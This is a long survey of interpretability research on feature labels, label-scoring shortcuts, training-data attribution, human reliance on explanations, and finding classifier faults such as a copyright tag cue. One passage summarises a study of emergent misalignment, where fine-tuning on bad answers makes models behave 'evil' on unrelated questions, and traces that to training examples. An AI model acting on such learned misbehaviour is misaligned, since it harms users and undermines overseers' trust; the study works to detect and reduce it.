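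The main comparison tested ten participants on GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014. Participants saw the images that activated a channel most and least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the guide images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a follow-up experiment, people who knew the technique did no better than people who didn't.

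The test was deliberately easy because the new photographs were also among those that activated the channel most or least. Borowski and colleagues mention that these extreme images may not show a feature that produces only 70% of the maximum activation.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. The largest network had about 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of one million. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time with photographs, and none of the networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

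Zimmermann and colleagues' results for weaker activations matter more for labelling. For two of the networks, they picked the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, but kept the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. People who can recognise the photographs that activate a unit most strongly may therefore have little idea what activates it more weakly.

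Zimmermann and colleagues consider this a fair test because the activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak for the strongest photographs. That makes a sudden change of meaning less likely, but a mix of goldfinches, wasps and road signs could also produce a smooth distribution. The two photographs were also closer in activation, which would make the choice harder even with a perfect label.

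### Highlighting what activates a feature

The photographs that activate a feature most strongly don't show which part of each photograph matters. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built sparse autoencoders into image classifiers whose layers multiply each input by weights that depend on that input. The networks have no biases, so the pixel contributions in a feature's heatmap add up exactly to the feature's activation.

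In a user study, 38 volunteers saw ten top-activating photographs for each feature and rated how interpretable it was, from 1 to 5. Some features came with heatmaps and others without, and nobody saw both versions of the same feature. The volunteers rated the autoencoders' features much higher than the network's own channels. Heatmaps raised the ratings of early-layer features by about 0.5 on average. A feature for upward curves gained 2.5 points, because people couldn't find the curves without a heatmap.

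The reported gain probably exaggerates the benefit of heatmaps because it covers only features that had averaged 2.5 or less without them. Some of those ratings were low by chance, so new raters would probably rate these features higher even without heatmaps. The volunteers were split into ten groups, so only about four people rated each version of a feature. The study also didn't test whether heatmaps helped people predict which new photographs would activate a feature.

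Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then named six features with an automatic tool that looks for the word whose matches in a set of images best fit the feature's activity. For each feature, they picked the best of the tool's top three suggestions. The names included "balls" and "jerseys", but a feature that seemed to stand for limbs got the name "flexible". Flexibility may well correlate with visible limbs in sports photographs, and the tool can suggest a word based on such a correlation alone.

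### High scores without reading the label

A label's score should depend on the label, but a method can score well on much of the test data without it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia, a website that stores labels and scores for features. The active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule can therefore answer "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label or the text. For 500 random features of GPT-2 small, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the labels.

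Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the website's code. If the marks in inactive passages were in random places instead, the rule would score 0.880, which isn't a statistically significant advantage over the language models. But another rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on where they were, scored 0.969.

A similar trick works for simulation. Suppose the middle token is the only one in each passage that activates the feature. A rule that predicts 1 for every middle token and 0 for all the others then has a correlation with the real activations of

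r = √((1 − π) / (1 − π + κ²))

Here π is the share of tokens that are the middle token of a passage, which is 1/17 for 17-token passages, and κ is the standard deviation of the middle tokens' activations divided by their mean. If κ is 0.5, r is about 0.89, even though the rule contains no information about the feature's meaning. On the real passages, where other tokens were sometimes active, r averaged 0.732.

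OpenAI's 2023 data have a different weakness because they list each neuron's top-activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity on the first five texts scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, which gives it some advantage.

None of this shows that the language models used these shortcuts. In the few fuzzing cases where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely chose that answer. But a high score is poor evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can score higher.

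Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random places to remove the position clue. Jev, a commercial model, then had an average correlation with activation of 0.331 when given the right labels and 0.013 when given labels shuffled between features. An open model with eight billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. Labels therefore contain information, although a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation. Chen recommends reporting every score next to that of the best rule that ignores the label, much as Korznikov and colleagues recommend random baselines for sparse autoencoders.

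*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that the details of the test procedure were the main source of variation in label scores, so a difference between two published scores may be due more to how researchers ran the tests than to the features.

### Better examples and interventions

Showing the labeller weaker activations too can help avoid overly narrow labels. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the developers of Delphi, a labelling system from the research group EleutherAI, found that top examples alone gave labels that were too narrow, while uniform sampling gave labels that were too broad. They got higher scores by sampling evenly from all levels of activation. Such a sample from the table above might include a goldfinch, a wasp and a taxi, which would rule out the label "goldfinch wing".

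Part of the improvement may come from making the labeller's examples more like the test examples, which also cover the different levels. Giving the labeller examples from each level is still reasonable if the label is supposed to describe everything the component responds to.

A wider sample can also reveal a component that is always active. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few features that were active on every image, and deleting them sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy. They suspect that these features represent an average that the autoencoder uses in every reconstruction. The top ten photographs for such a feature might still share a theme, but naming the feature after that theme would be misleading.

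Even a label that predicts activation perfectly may not describe what a component does, because a network can encode a property without using it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* therefore recommends also changing the component's activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies. The swap from "Texas" to "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku was such a test, and the answer "Sacramento" supported both labels.

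The test has to distinguish between the possible labels. Switching off the component in the table might lower the goldfinch score whether the component detects goldfinch wings or yellow next to black, so switching it off on a photograph of a wasp would be more useful. If the wasp score fell, "goldfinch wing" would be too narrow. If the score stayed the same, "yellow next to black" could still describe what activates the component, because the network might not use the component to recognise wasps, or other components might do the same job.

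### Tracing a component to its training data

Top-activating examples show when a component is active, but not which training data formed it. Influence functions can estimate this too.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for attention heads. They replaced the query's loss with a measure of how well a head does its job, and counted only each training example's effect on that head's weights. They mainly studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "thistle seed" and later "thistle", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "seed" next.

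The researchers worked with four small language models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and ranked the samples from the part of training in which these heads form by influence. When they retrained the models without the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, the heads were delayed or weakened. Repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Random samples had no such effect. This result is much clearer than the one Luo and colleagues got by deleting influential fine-tuning examples.

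The most influential samples were very repetitive, and included LaTeX, XML, database entries and meaningless strings repeated many times. Calling them "repetitive" is another case of labelling from top examples. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns that a readable label is only a hypothesis, since several properties of a text could produce the same score. As a test of this label, a language model described the patterns in 2,000 influential samples and wrote programs to generate similar text. Adding the generated text raised the strength of the induction heads by about 10–16% at the end of the test period, which supports the idea that the repeated structure, rather than the subject of the text, matters.

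These samples mostly affected how quickly the heads formed. Models trained with and without them eventually had induction heads of similar strength, and the heads continued to develop even when training skipped 95% of the samples in the period. So the XML files don't explain why the model has induction heads at all. The heads probably form without them because much ordinary text also contains repetition. The method also leaves out how the training data affects the earlier heads that an induction head depends on. The paper offers only preliminary examples for sparse autoencoder features.

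In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trace directions in a layer's activations back to training examples. These directions can be features from a sparse autoencoder. Their main test concerned emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned language models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as dangerous medical advice. They then ranked the examples by their estimated influence on a direction for "evil", removed the highest-ranked ones and trained again. With Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced evil behaviour on all four datasets more than removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence functions. Another language model judged the behaviour.

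For 1,000 training examples, both methods took nearly 20 minutes. Kowal and colleagues also derived a much simpler approximation that took 57 seconds. It scores an example z as

s(z) = v · a(z)

where v is the direction and a(z) is the layer's activation vector for that example. In other words, it finds the direction's top-activating examples in the training data. In many of the tests, this and another approximation did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

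However, an example can activate a direction strongly without having taught the model anything. Suppose an answer in the training data has an activation of 5 along v, but before fine-tuning, the model's own answer to the same question already had 4.8. Training on this example would probably change little. An answer with an activation of 3 should matter more if the model's own answer had 0. The other approximation subtracts the two activations, so these examples score 0.2 and 3. It took 142 seconds because the model had to generate its own answers first.

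All these rankings also depend on the direction having the right label. If a direction called "evil" mainly responded to blunt language, the method would find examples that made the model blunt. Retraining helps catch this mistake because the judge rates what the model writes, not how active the direction is.

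## What people understand and decide when shown these explanations

A correct label for a component may not help the birdwatcher, who mainly wants to know whether to believe the network's answer, "goldfinch". Testing whether an explanation helps with that decision requires experiments on people.

### Liking, predicting, noticing errors and deciding

Such experiments have measured at least four different outcomes:

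- The birdwatcher may like the explanation, for example because it seems clear or makes her trust the network.
- She may become better at predicting what the network will do.
- She may become better at noticing when the network is wrong.
- She may identify more birds correctly with the explanation than without it.

An explanation can help someone predict a network's answer without helping her judge whether that answer is correct. If a heatmap always highlights thistles, a birdwatcher may learn to predict that the network will call any bird on a thistle a goldfinch, but she still won't know which species the bird is.

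Trust is also a poor guide to behaviour, because someone can distrust a system and still follow its advice, or trust it and follow advice that is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with a model's advice. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones.

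Suppose the network only has to choose between "goldfinch" and "siskin", so that rejecting a wrong label gives the right one. The birdwatcher's accuracy is then

accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·r

where a is the share of the network's labels that are right, c is the share of right labels she accepts, and r is the share of wrong labels she rejects. If the network is right 90% of the time, and she accepts 80% of its right labels and rejects 60% of its wrong ones, her accuracy is 0.72 + 0.06 = 78%. Now suppose an explanation makes her more inclined to accept everything, so c rises to 90% and r falls to 50%. Her accuracy rises to 86%, although she has become worse at noticing errors.

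Suppose a person answers 70% of cases correctly without help, 78% when she sees the network's label, and 86% when she also sees an explanation. A study that compared only 70% with 86% would attribute the whole 16-point gain to the explanation, although half of it came from seeing the label. Experiments therefore need a group that sees only the model's answer. Even 86% is less than the 90% she would get by accepting every label, so she and the network have not achieved complementary performance, which requires them to do better together than either does alone.

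The same change in behaviour would look harmful in a test where the network made more errors. If it were right on only a third of the photographs, her accuracy would fall from about 67% to 63%. Many experiments deliberately include extra errors to have enough to study, so their results may not apply to a model in normal use.

Experiments can also compare an explanation with another kind of help. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Tschandl and colleagues that used three forms of support: a probability for each diagnosis, a probability that the lesion was malignant, and images of similar lesions. Such a comparison can show whether the images are more useful to a clinician than a probability, which takes much less time to read.

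### Recognising the model's choice without recognising its errors

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested heatmaps and prototypes on 950 people recruited online, in 19 studies of 50 participants each. They used four methods:

- Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the activations and gradients of a late layer.
- BagNet scores small regions of a photograph separately and adds up the scores for each label.
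- ProtoPNet compares parts of the photograph with its prototypes.
- ProtoTree is a decision tree in which each question is whether a certain prototype is present.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible labels and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the names of the labels so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. The results for bird photographs were:

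| Method | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right | Correct label picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to believe a prediction that comes with an explanation. But no group judged predictions without explanations, because with the names hidden it would have had no basis for judging them. Participants may instead accept most answers from any system they expect to work.

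Grad-CAM's much higher 71.2% in the last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly, so anyone who could recognise the network's preferred label had also found the correct one. On photographs that the network got wrong, participants identified the network's choice 53.6% of the time and the correct label 26.4% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The heatmaps helped people predict the network's output but barely helped them notice its errors.

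BagNet's heatmaps were harder to use, even for predicting the model's output. BagNet is designed to output the label with the strongest heatmap, so participants only had to find the heatmap with the most red and least blue. They picked the right one for about half of the photographs BagNet classified correctly and 30% of those it got wrong.

People's judgments of what looks alike also differed from the prototype models' scores. Participants' ratings of how similar two patches were correlated only weakly (0.06) with ProtoTree's scores and had no statistically significant relationship with ProtoPNet's. Someone who agrees that two patches look alike may therefore be judging their similarity on a different basis from the network.

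*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* objects that the study groups prototypes by class and hides their activation values, so participants don't follow the model's procedure. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague concepts such as similarity are unreliable. Both objections are reasonable, but early trials had shown that participants couldn't manage the full procedure. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and takes up to ten steps to reach a label, so the final study asked people to make only the last two decisions. The results therefore apply to simplified explanations, and the complete ones may well be harder to use.

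Participants still liked having explanations. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 on average after the task, and at 3.5 after learning their scores. Poché and colleagues likewise report that people generally find similar examples more convincing than other explanations, but this preference doesn't show whether people notice more errors.

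### Nearest neighbours against heatmaps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 participants judged whether an image network called ResNet-34 had labelled a photograph correctly. They all saw the photograph, the network's label, and its confidence in that label. One group saw no explanation. The others also saw either one of three kinds of heatmap or the three training photographs with that label that were closest to the one shown, as measured in one of the network's late layers.

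One heatmap came from Grad-CAM and another from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the part of the photograph that best supports the label. The third highlighted the most noticeable object without using the classifier. If people did as well with this heatmap as with the others, any benefit from the heatmaps couldn't come from learning how the network had reached its label.

Half of the participants worked with ImageNet photographs, which cover everyday objects and animals, and half with photographs of 120 dog breeds. The network was right on a third of the photographs and wrong on another third. The remaining third contained small changes designed to fool it. Average accuracy was:

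| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did best with the neighbours, and the advantage over Grad-CAM was statistically significant. People did no better with Grad-CAM than with the heatmap that ignored the classifier. On dog images, people did significantly worse with the neighbours or Extremal Perturbation than with the label and confidence alone.

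The neighbours helped on ImageNet partly by making errors visible. In one case, the network labelled a bee-eater a lorikeet. The closest lorikeets all had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so participants could see that the label was wrong. When the network was right but had low confidence, for instance because leaves hid part of an animal, similar photographs could confirm the label. Heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether or not the label was right.

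The experiment may understate how much examples help. Before each question, every participant saw a short definition of the predicted label and three random training photographs with that label. The group shown "nothing else" therefore also saw examples, so the comparison measures what the closest examples add to random ones.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for ordinary photographs, without the deliberate changes and with right and wrong labels in their usual proportions. For comparison, they used a rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is above a threshold. On ImageNet, this rule was correct about 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and those shown the best heatmap reached 88.8%. About half of the gain over the rule therefore came from having a person judge the label, without any explanation.

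On dogs, the rule scored 81.1%. People scored lower with confidence alone or with any heatmap, but they scored 82.9% with the neighbours. The neighbours were therefore the most helpful explanation for ordinary dog photographs, but among the least helpful for the mixture with many errors. The most likely reason is that people shown explanations tended to accept more labels, which improves accuracy when most labels are right but lowers it when two thirds are wrong, as in the birdwatcher's case above.

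A follow-up tested 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet. The six who used neighbours averaged 76.7%, compared with 68.0% for the five who used Grad-CAM. This fits the main result, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to who was in each group.

Automatic scores poorly predicted which heatmaps would help people. Researchers often rate a heatmap by how well it overlaps a box drawn around the object, but a heatmap can cover a whole bird without showing whether the bird is a goldfinch or a siskin. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, three such scores correlated only 0.15 to 0.22 with people's accuracy, and the other correlations were close to zero.

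### Typical examples instead of the closest ones

If a network mistakes a goldfinch for a siskin, the siskin images closest to the photograph are likely to be the ones that look most like goldfinches, so they make the wrong label seem plausible. A typical siskin, with its black cap and streaked flanks, would make the mistake easier to see.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* tests this idea on handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. The method first finds small regions of the image that consistently matter for each digit. It then makes an average-looking version of the digit by taking the median brightness of every pixel across the training images. Finally, it gives each training image N with the predicted label the score

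L = Σ_i ‖M_i ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where P is the median image and M_i is a mask that keeps only the i-th important region. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation.

The query affects the result only through its predicted label and an earlier step that retrieves candidates. Because this formula doesn't include the query itself, the chosen images are more like prototypes than ordinary neighbours. On average, they were further from the query than ordinary neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the median image (4.14 against 5.55).

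The user study had 98 native English speakers, who each judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong. One group saw these typical images, and the other saw neighbours chosen by a twin system that compares contributions. On a correctness scale from 1 to 5, the group with typical images rated wrong predictions lower (2.49 against 2.83), while both groups rated right predictions almost the same (4.33 and 4.35). The typical images therefore made people better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious of all predictions.

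They also judged 70% of the predictions correctly, compared with 65% in the other group, and took about 13 seconds per prediction instead of 16. But they didn't find the examples more helpful, trust the system more or feel more satisfied with it. A developer who chose between the methods by asking users which they liked would probably have missed the difference.

Both groups saw examples, so the study measures only the advantage of one selection over another, not whether examples help. Some benefit is plausible, because participants who couldn't read Kannada may have had little other information to use. The digits were also clean and centred, which makes a median image recognisable, whereas the median of a thousand siskin photographs in different poses would be a blur.

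### Thinking aloud about examples and features

Explanations of tables and text raise a different problem, because readers can't see at a glance that a row of numbers looks wrong. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to explain their reasoning while they worked with a model. Half used details such as age, education and occupation to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000. The other half guessed people's professions from short online biographies.

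Each participant first judged 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases with the model's predictions, eight with feature contributions and eight with examples. The contributions came from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one case. The examples were the two nearest training cases, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer. The classifiers were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the study tests ways of presenting an explanation rather than a method for neural networks.

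Showing participants feature contributions didn't improve on their unaided decisions, and it led them to accept wrong predictions. Examples reduced this overreliance, and participants who saw them did better than either people or the model alone. They couldn't have achieved this just by copying the true answer of the nearest case, which would have been right only 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for professions.

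The participants' comments suggest why. In the biographies, LIME's contributions appeared as coloured highlights on the text, and one participant said they scanned the colours instead of reading. Another complained that the highlights made them "think less". Examples appeared separately, so people could judge the case before looking at them, or ignore them if they already felt sure. One participant overruled the model about a truck driver because he knew that drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot.

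People with a weak opinion, by contrast, searched the explanation for a sign that the model was wrong and tended to accept the prediction if they found none. When the explanation is a list of contributions, they may agree simply because they don't know how much age or occupation should count.

The result is encouraging but preliminary. The statistical analysis was exploratory, most participants had experience with machine learning, and no group saw the model's prediction alone. The researchers also picked cases on which the model was right only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75–81% in ordinary use. This made it much easier for people to beat the model.

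### Four kinds of explanation for loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, ran a larger study that did include a group shown the model's answer without an explanation. Their 288 participants decided whether to approve loan applications and earned a small payment for each correct decision. One group had no help. A second saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation each: three similar applications, feature contributions, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals.

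Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without it. The researchers had expected feature contributions to give the highest accuracy, but found no significant difference between the groups. Examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or effort.

Confidence mattered much more. The odds that a participant agreed with the model were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high. The results for the eight applications were:

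| Model's prediction | Model's confidence | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High | 90.4% |
| Right | High | 85.4% |
| Right | Low | 71.2% |
| Right | Low | 56.2% |
| Right | Low | 44.2% |
| Wrong | Low | 72.1% |
| Wrong | High | 72.9% |
| Wrong | High | 85.4% |

On average, participants agreed with 69.5% of the right predictions and 76.8% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was about 52%, lower than the 62.5% they would have reached by accepting every prediction. The study used only eight applications, so these averages depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Participants also didn't record their own opinion before seeing the model's prediction, so some of the agreement may not reflect reliance on the model. An application that led the model to a wrong prediction may have led participants to the same conclusion on their own.

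In an unplanned analysis, counterfactuals had the most promising results. On the statistical model's scale, they raised accuracy by 0.87, but a separate term lowered it by 0.84 when the prediction was right. Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but sometimes confuse people when the prediction is right. There is a simpler interpretation if the analysis used wrong predictions as its baseline, as is common. The two terms would then add up to 0.03 for right predictions, so counterfactuals would have made almost no difference there and helped people mainly when the prediction was wrong.

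A counterfactual can give readers a reason to doubt a model's decision, for example by showing that the model would have approved a refused loan after a trivial change to the application. But the study found no differences between counterfactuals and the other conditions with a model, so this benefit needs a new test.

Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature contributions. Here too, the explanation people found clearest wasn't the one with the best results.

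The study also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored high on it were no more accurate than the others and didn't find the task easier. Both groups said they paid most attention to the application, then the explanation, then the information about the model. The task may have been too hard for the trait to matter, since most participants knew little about loans.

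### When examples reduce overreliance and when they increase it

Cau and Spano summarise two earlier results that seem to conflict. In the income task of Chen and colleagues, when the model was right, people were more accurate with examples than with no help from a model. In a 2023 stock-trading study by Cau and other colleagues, examples made people more likely to follow a confident but wrong model than feature contributions or rules did.

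These two findings are compatible because one is about right predictions and the other about wrong ones. If examples simply made people accept more predictions, that would explain both findings, but not why examples also reduced overreliance in Chen and colleagues' study.

The content of the examples may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues showed the true answer for each neighbour as well as the model's prediction. If the model had wrongly predicted a high income for a very similar person, a participant had good reason to doubt its current prediction. The loan study showed only the model's predictions for the neighbours. A model usually makes the same prediction for close neighbours, so all three examples can match its prediction for the current case even if all four predictions are wrong. This could be why examples made no measurable difference to loan decisions.

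Familiarity with the task probably matters too. Most people have some idea what a truck driver or an engineer earns, but few can tell from a table whether a share price will rise. Nguyen and colleagues' results support this explanation. The network and the way of choosing neighbours were the same for both sets of photographs, but neighbours helped people reject wrong labels for altered ImageNet photographs and made them more likely to accept wrong labels for altered dog photographs.

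However, dog breeds are also more alike than everyday objects. Someone who sees a Gordon setter labelled as a mountain dog, next to three mountain dogs, may miss the error because all four dogs are large, black and brown. The Kannada study suggests that expertise isn't always necessary, since people who couldn't read the script still noticed more errors when the examples made the mismatch easier to see. Examples may therefore work best when the person deciding can easily see the difference between the right and wrong answers, either because they have expertise or because the classes look very different.

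High confidence could increase overreliance by giving people a reason not to check. Chen and colleagues describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the ease of accepting the answer. By this account, people are more likely to catch an error with an example they can compare to the query in two seconds than with one that takes a minute, even if both contain the same information. Interventions that slow people down can reduce overreliance, but people like them less.

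The comparison groups also differ. The income result compares examples with no model, and the stock-trading result compares them with other explanations, so neither shows what examples add to the model's answer. The experiments that compared the answer plus examples with the answer alone found that examples helped with everyday photographs, hurt with a difficult mixture of dog photographs and had no significant effect with loans. Wang and Yin, whom Chen and colleagues cite, found that examples were worse than feature explanations at helping people rely on a model appropriately.

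Results on other ways of improving reliance are similarly mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. They classified the effects of the interventions as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Seven of the 22 experiments used a simulated model instead of a real one. Twenty studied novices, so a clinician or a loan officer might respond differently.

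### Sparse features, graphs and influential documents

All the decompositions in these experiments divided a prediction among its inputs or among similarities to prototypes. No participant saw sparse autoencoder features, an attribution graph or a list of influential training documents.

The evidence for those explanations comes from other kinds of test. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, themselves judged whether their graphs gave satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku. SAEBench scores sparse autoencoders automatically. Borowski and colleagues tested ordinary participants, but asked them which photographs would activate a component and didn't ask them to make any decision about the network's answer. People might do well at that task and still be unable to tell whether an answer is wrong.

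An experiment on decisions could give one group a language model's answers and another group the same answers with attribution graphs, and include enough wrong answers to measure overreliance. The graphs would need heavy simplification, because a pruned attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes, and people in the HIVE pilot studies found even ten steps through a decision tree overwhelming. But simplifying a graph might remove the part that would have revealed the error.

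Influential documents are easier to read, but they could mislead people in the same way as the neighbours of a wrongly labelled dog. If a model learned a false claim from a web page, a method that correctly finds the page will show the reader the same false claim. The page is useful for learning where the answer came from, but a reader who wants to know whether the answer is true may take it as confirmation.

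## Using parts and examples to find faults in models

An explanation can help a developer if it reveals a fault that she can fix for every user, even if it doesn't help anyone judge an individual photograph. To show that a method is useful in this way, researchers have to confirm that the fault is real and that simpler approaches, such as reading the data or trying new inputs, would not have found it just as easily.

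### A copyright tag on photographs of horses

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, which compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard dataset of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns from all over an image in one long vector and then applies a linear classifier. They were scored by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks photographs of the right object above the rest. The network scored 72.1% overall and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0%. On horses they were nearly equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%, and none of these scores indicated a problem.

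The researchers then made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's often highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag because they came from the same online collection. Apparently nobody had noticed this in the years researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark.

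To confirm the fault, they edited the photographs. When they removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled it a horse. This evidence doesn't depend on relevance propagation, so even someone who distrusts heatmaps should accept it.

The older classifier had a similar problem with boats, which it recognised mainly by the water below them. Given a picture of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane". *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had proposed a simple measure of this dependence on surroundings. It divides the average relevance of the pixels outside the box drawn around an object by the average inside it. If the averages are 0.02 outside and 0.01 inside, the ratio is 2, and the label is worth checking. The measure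 works only if someone has drawn the boxes, and it doesn't show whether the relevance outside them falls on a tag or on water.

### Grouping the heatmaps

Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one by one is slow, so *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* also introduced a way to group them, called spectral relevance analysis. It shrinks all the heatmaps for a label to a small grid, such as 20 by 20, and links each one to the heatmaps most like it. It then estimates the number of groups from the matrix

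L = D − W

where W holds the strength of the link between each pair of heatmaps, and D has the total strength of each heatmap's links on its diagonal. The number of eigenvalues of L that are exactly zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a link of strength 1 within each pair. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If a weak link of 0.1 connects the pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now zero, but the jump from 0.095 to 2 still indicates two groups.

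This analysis found four groups among the older classifier's horse photographs. One had horses with riders, another had hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding, and the last two had the tag, one on upright photographs and the other on wide ones. The researchers already knew about the tag from inspecting heatmaps by hand, so it was not a new discovery.

The neural network's heatmaps for "aeroplane" fell into clearly separate groups, and in one of them the network was relying on the edges of the image. The network needs square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes, this usually produced a strip of plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the fault. The researchers had missed it when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 labels themselves.

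Two simpler tools did worse. Grouping the photographs instead of the heatmaps sorted them by scene and colour, and the tag didn't stand out. Comparing the two classifiers' performance label by label drew attention to birds, dogs and sheep, where the network was much better, and away from horses and aeroplanes. However, nobody tested whether a person who spent an hour looking through the horse photographs would have noticed the tag. Grouping heatmaps on a grid also works best for clues that stay in one place, as the tag and the padding do. If a classifier recognised goldfinches by thistles, which can appear anywhere in a photograph, its heatmaps might not form a group.

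### Wrong labels and accidental clues

Koh and Liang also used influence functions to look for errors in training data. One approach is to estimate how much removing each training example would raise the model's loss on that example. A high estimate means that the model fits the example largely because it trained on it, as one would expect if the label were wrong. A person can then check the examples with the highest estimates first. In the one-weight model with training values of 1, 2 and 6, the estimates are 2.67, 0.67 and 6, so the person would start with the training value of 6.

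The squared errors for those three values are 4, 1 and 9, which are in the same proportions, so sorting the examples by their training loss would have worked equally well without a Hessian. In larger models the two rankings can differ, because the estimate also depends on how unusual an example's inputs are. But the training loss takes so little compute that influence functions are worth using only if they clearly outperform it.

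Sparse autoencoders have exposed wrong labels too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a feature that was active on ungrammatical text in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Some sentences labelled grammatical also activated the feature, and most of these turned out to be ungrammatical. To check how common such errors were, the researchers used three language models to classify 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. In an earlier study, native English speakers disagreed with only 13% of the labels for the sentences they judged, so the 25% figure may be too high.

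A logistic regression classifier trained on the language model's activations revealed the same kind of errors. On sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the feature agreed with the vote more often than the trained classifiers did. This is weak evidence that the feature is better, because with only two possible labels, agreeing with the vote on those sentences just means disagreeing with the label, which random guesses would do half the time. On the full test set, the feature and the trained classifiers were about equally accurate.

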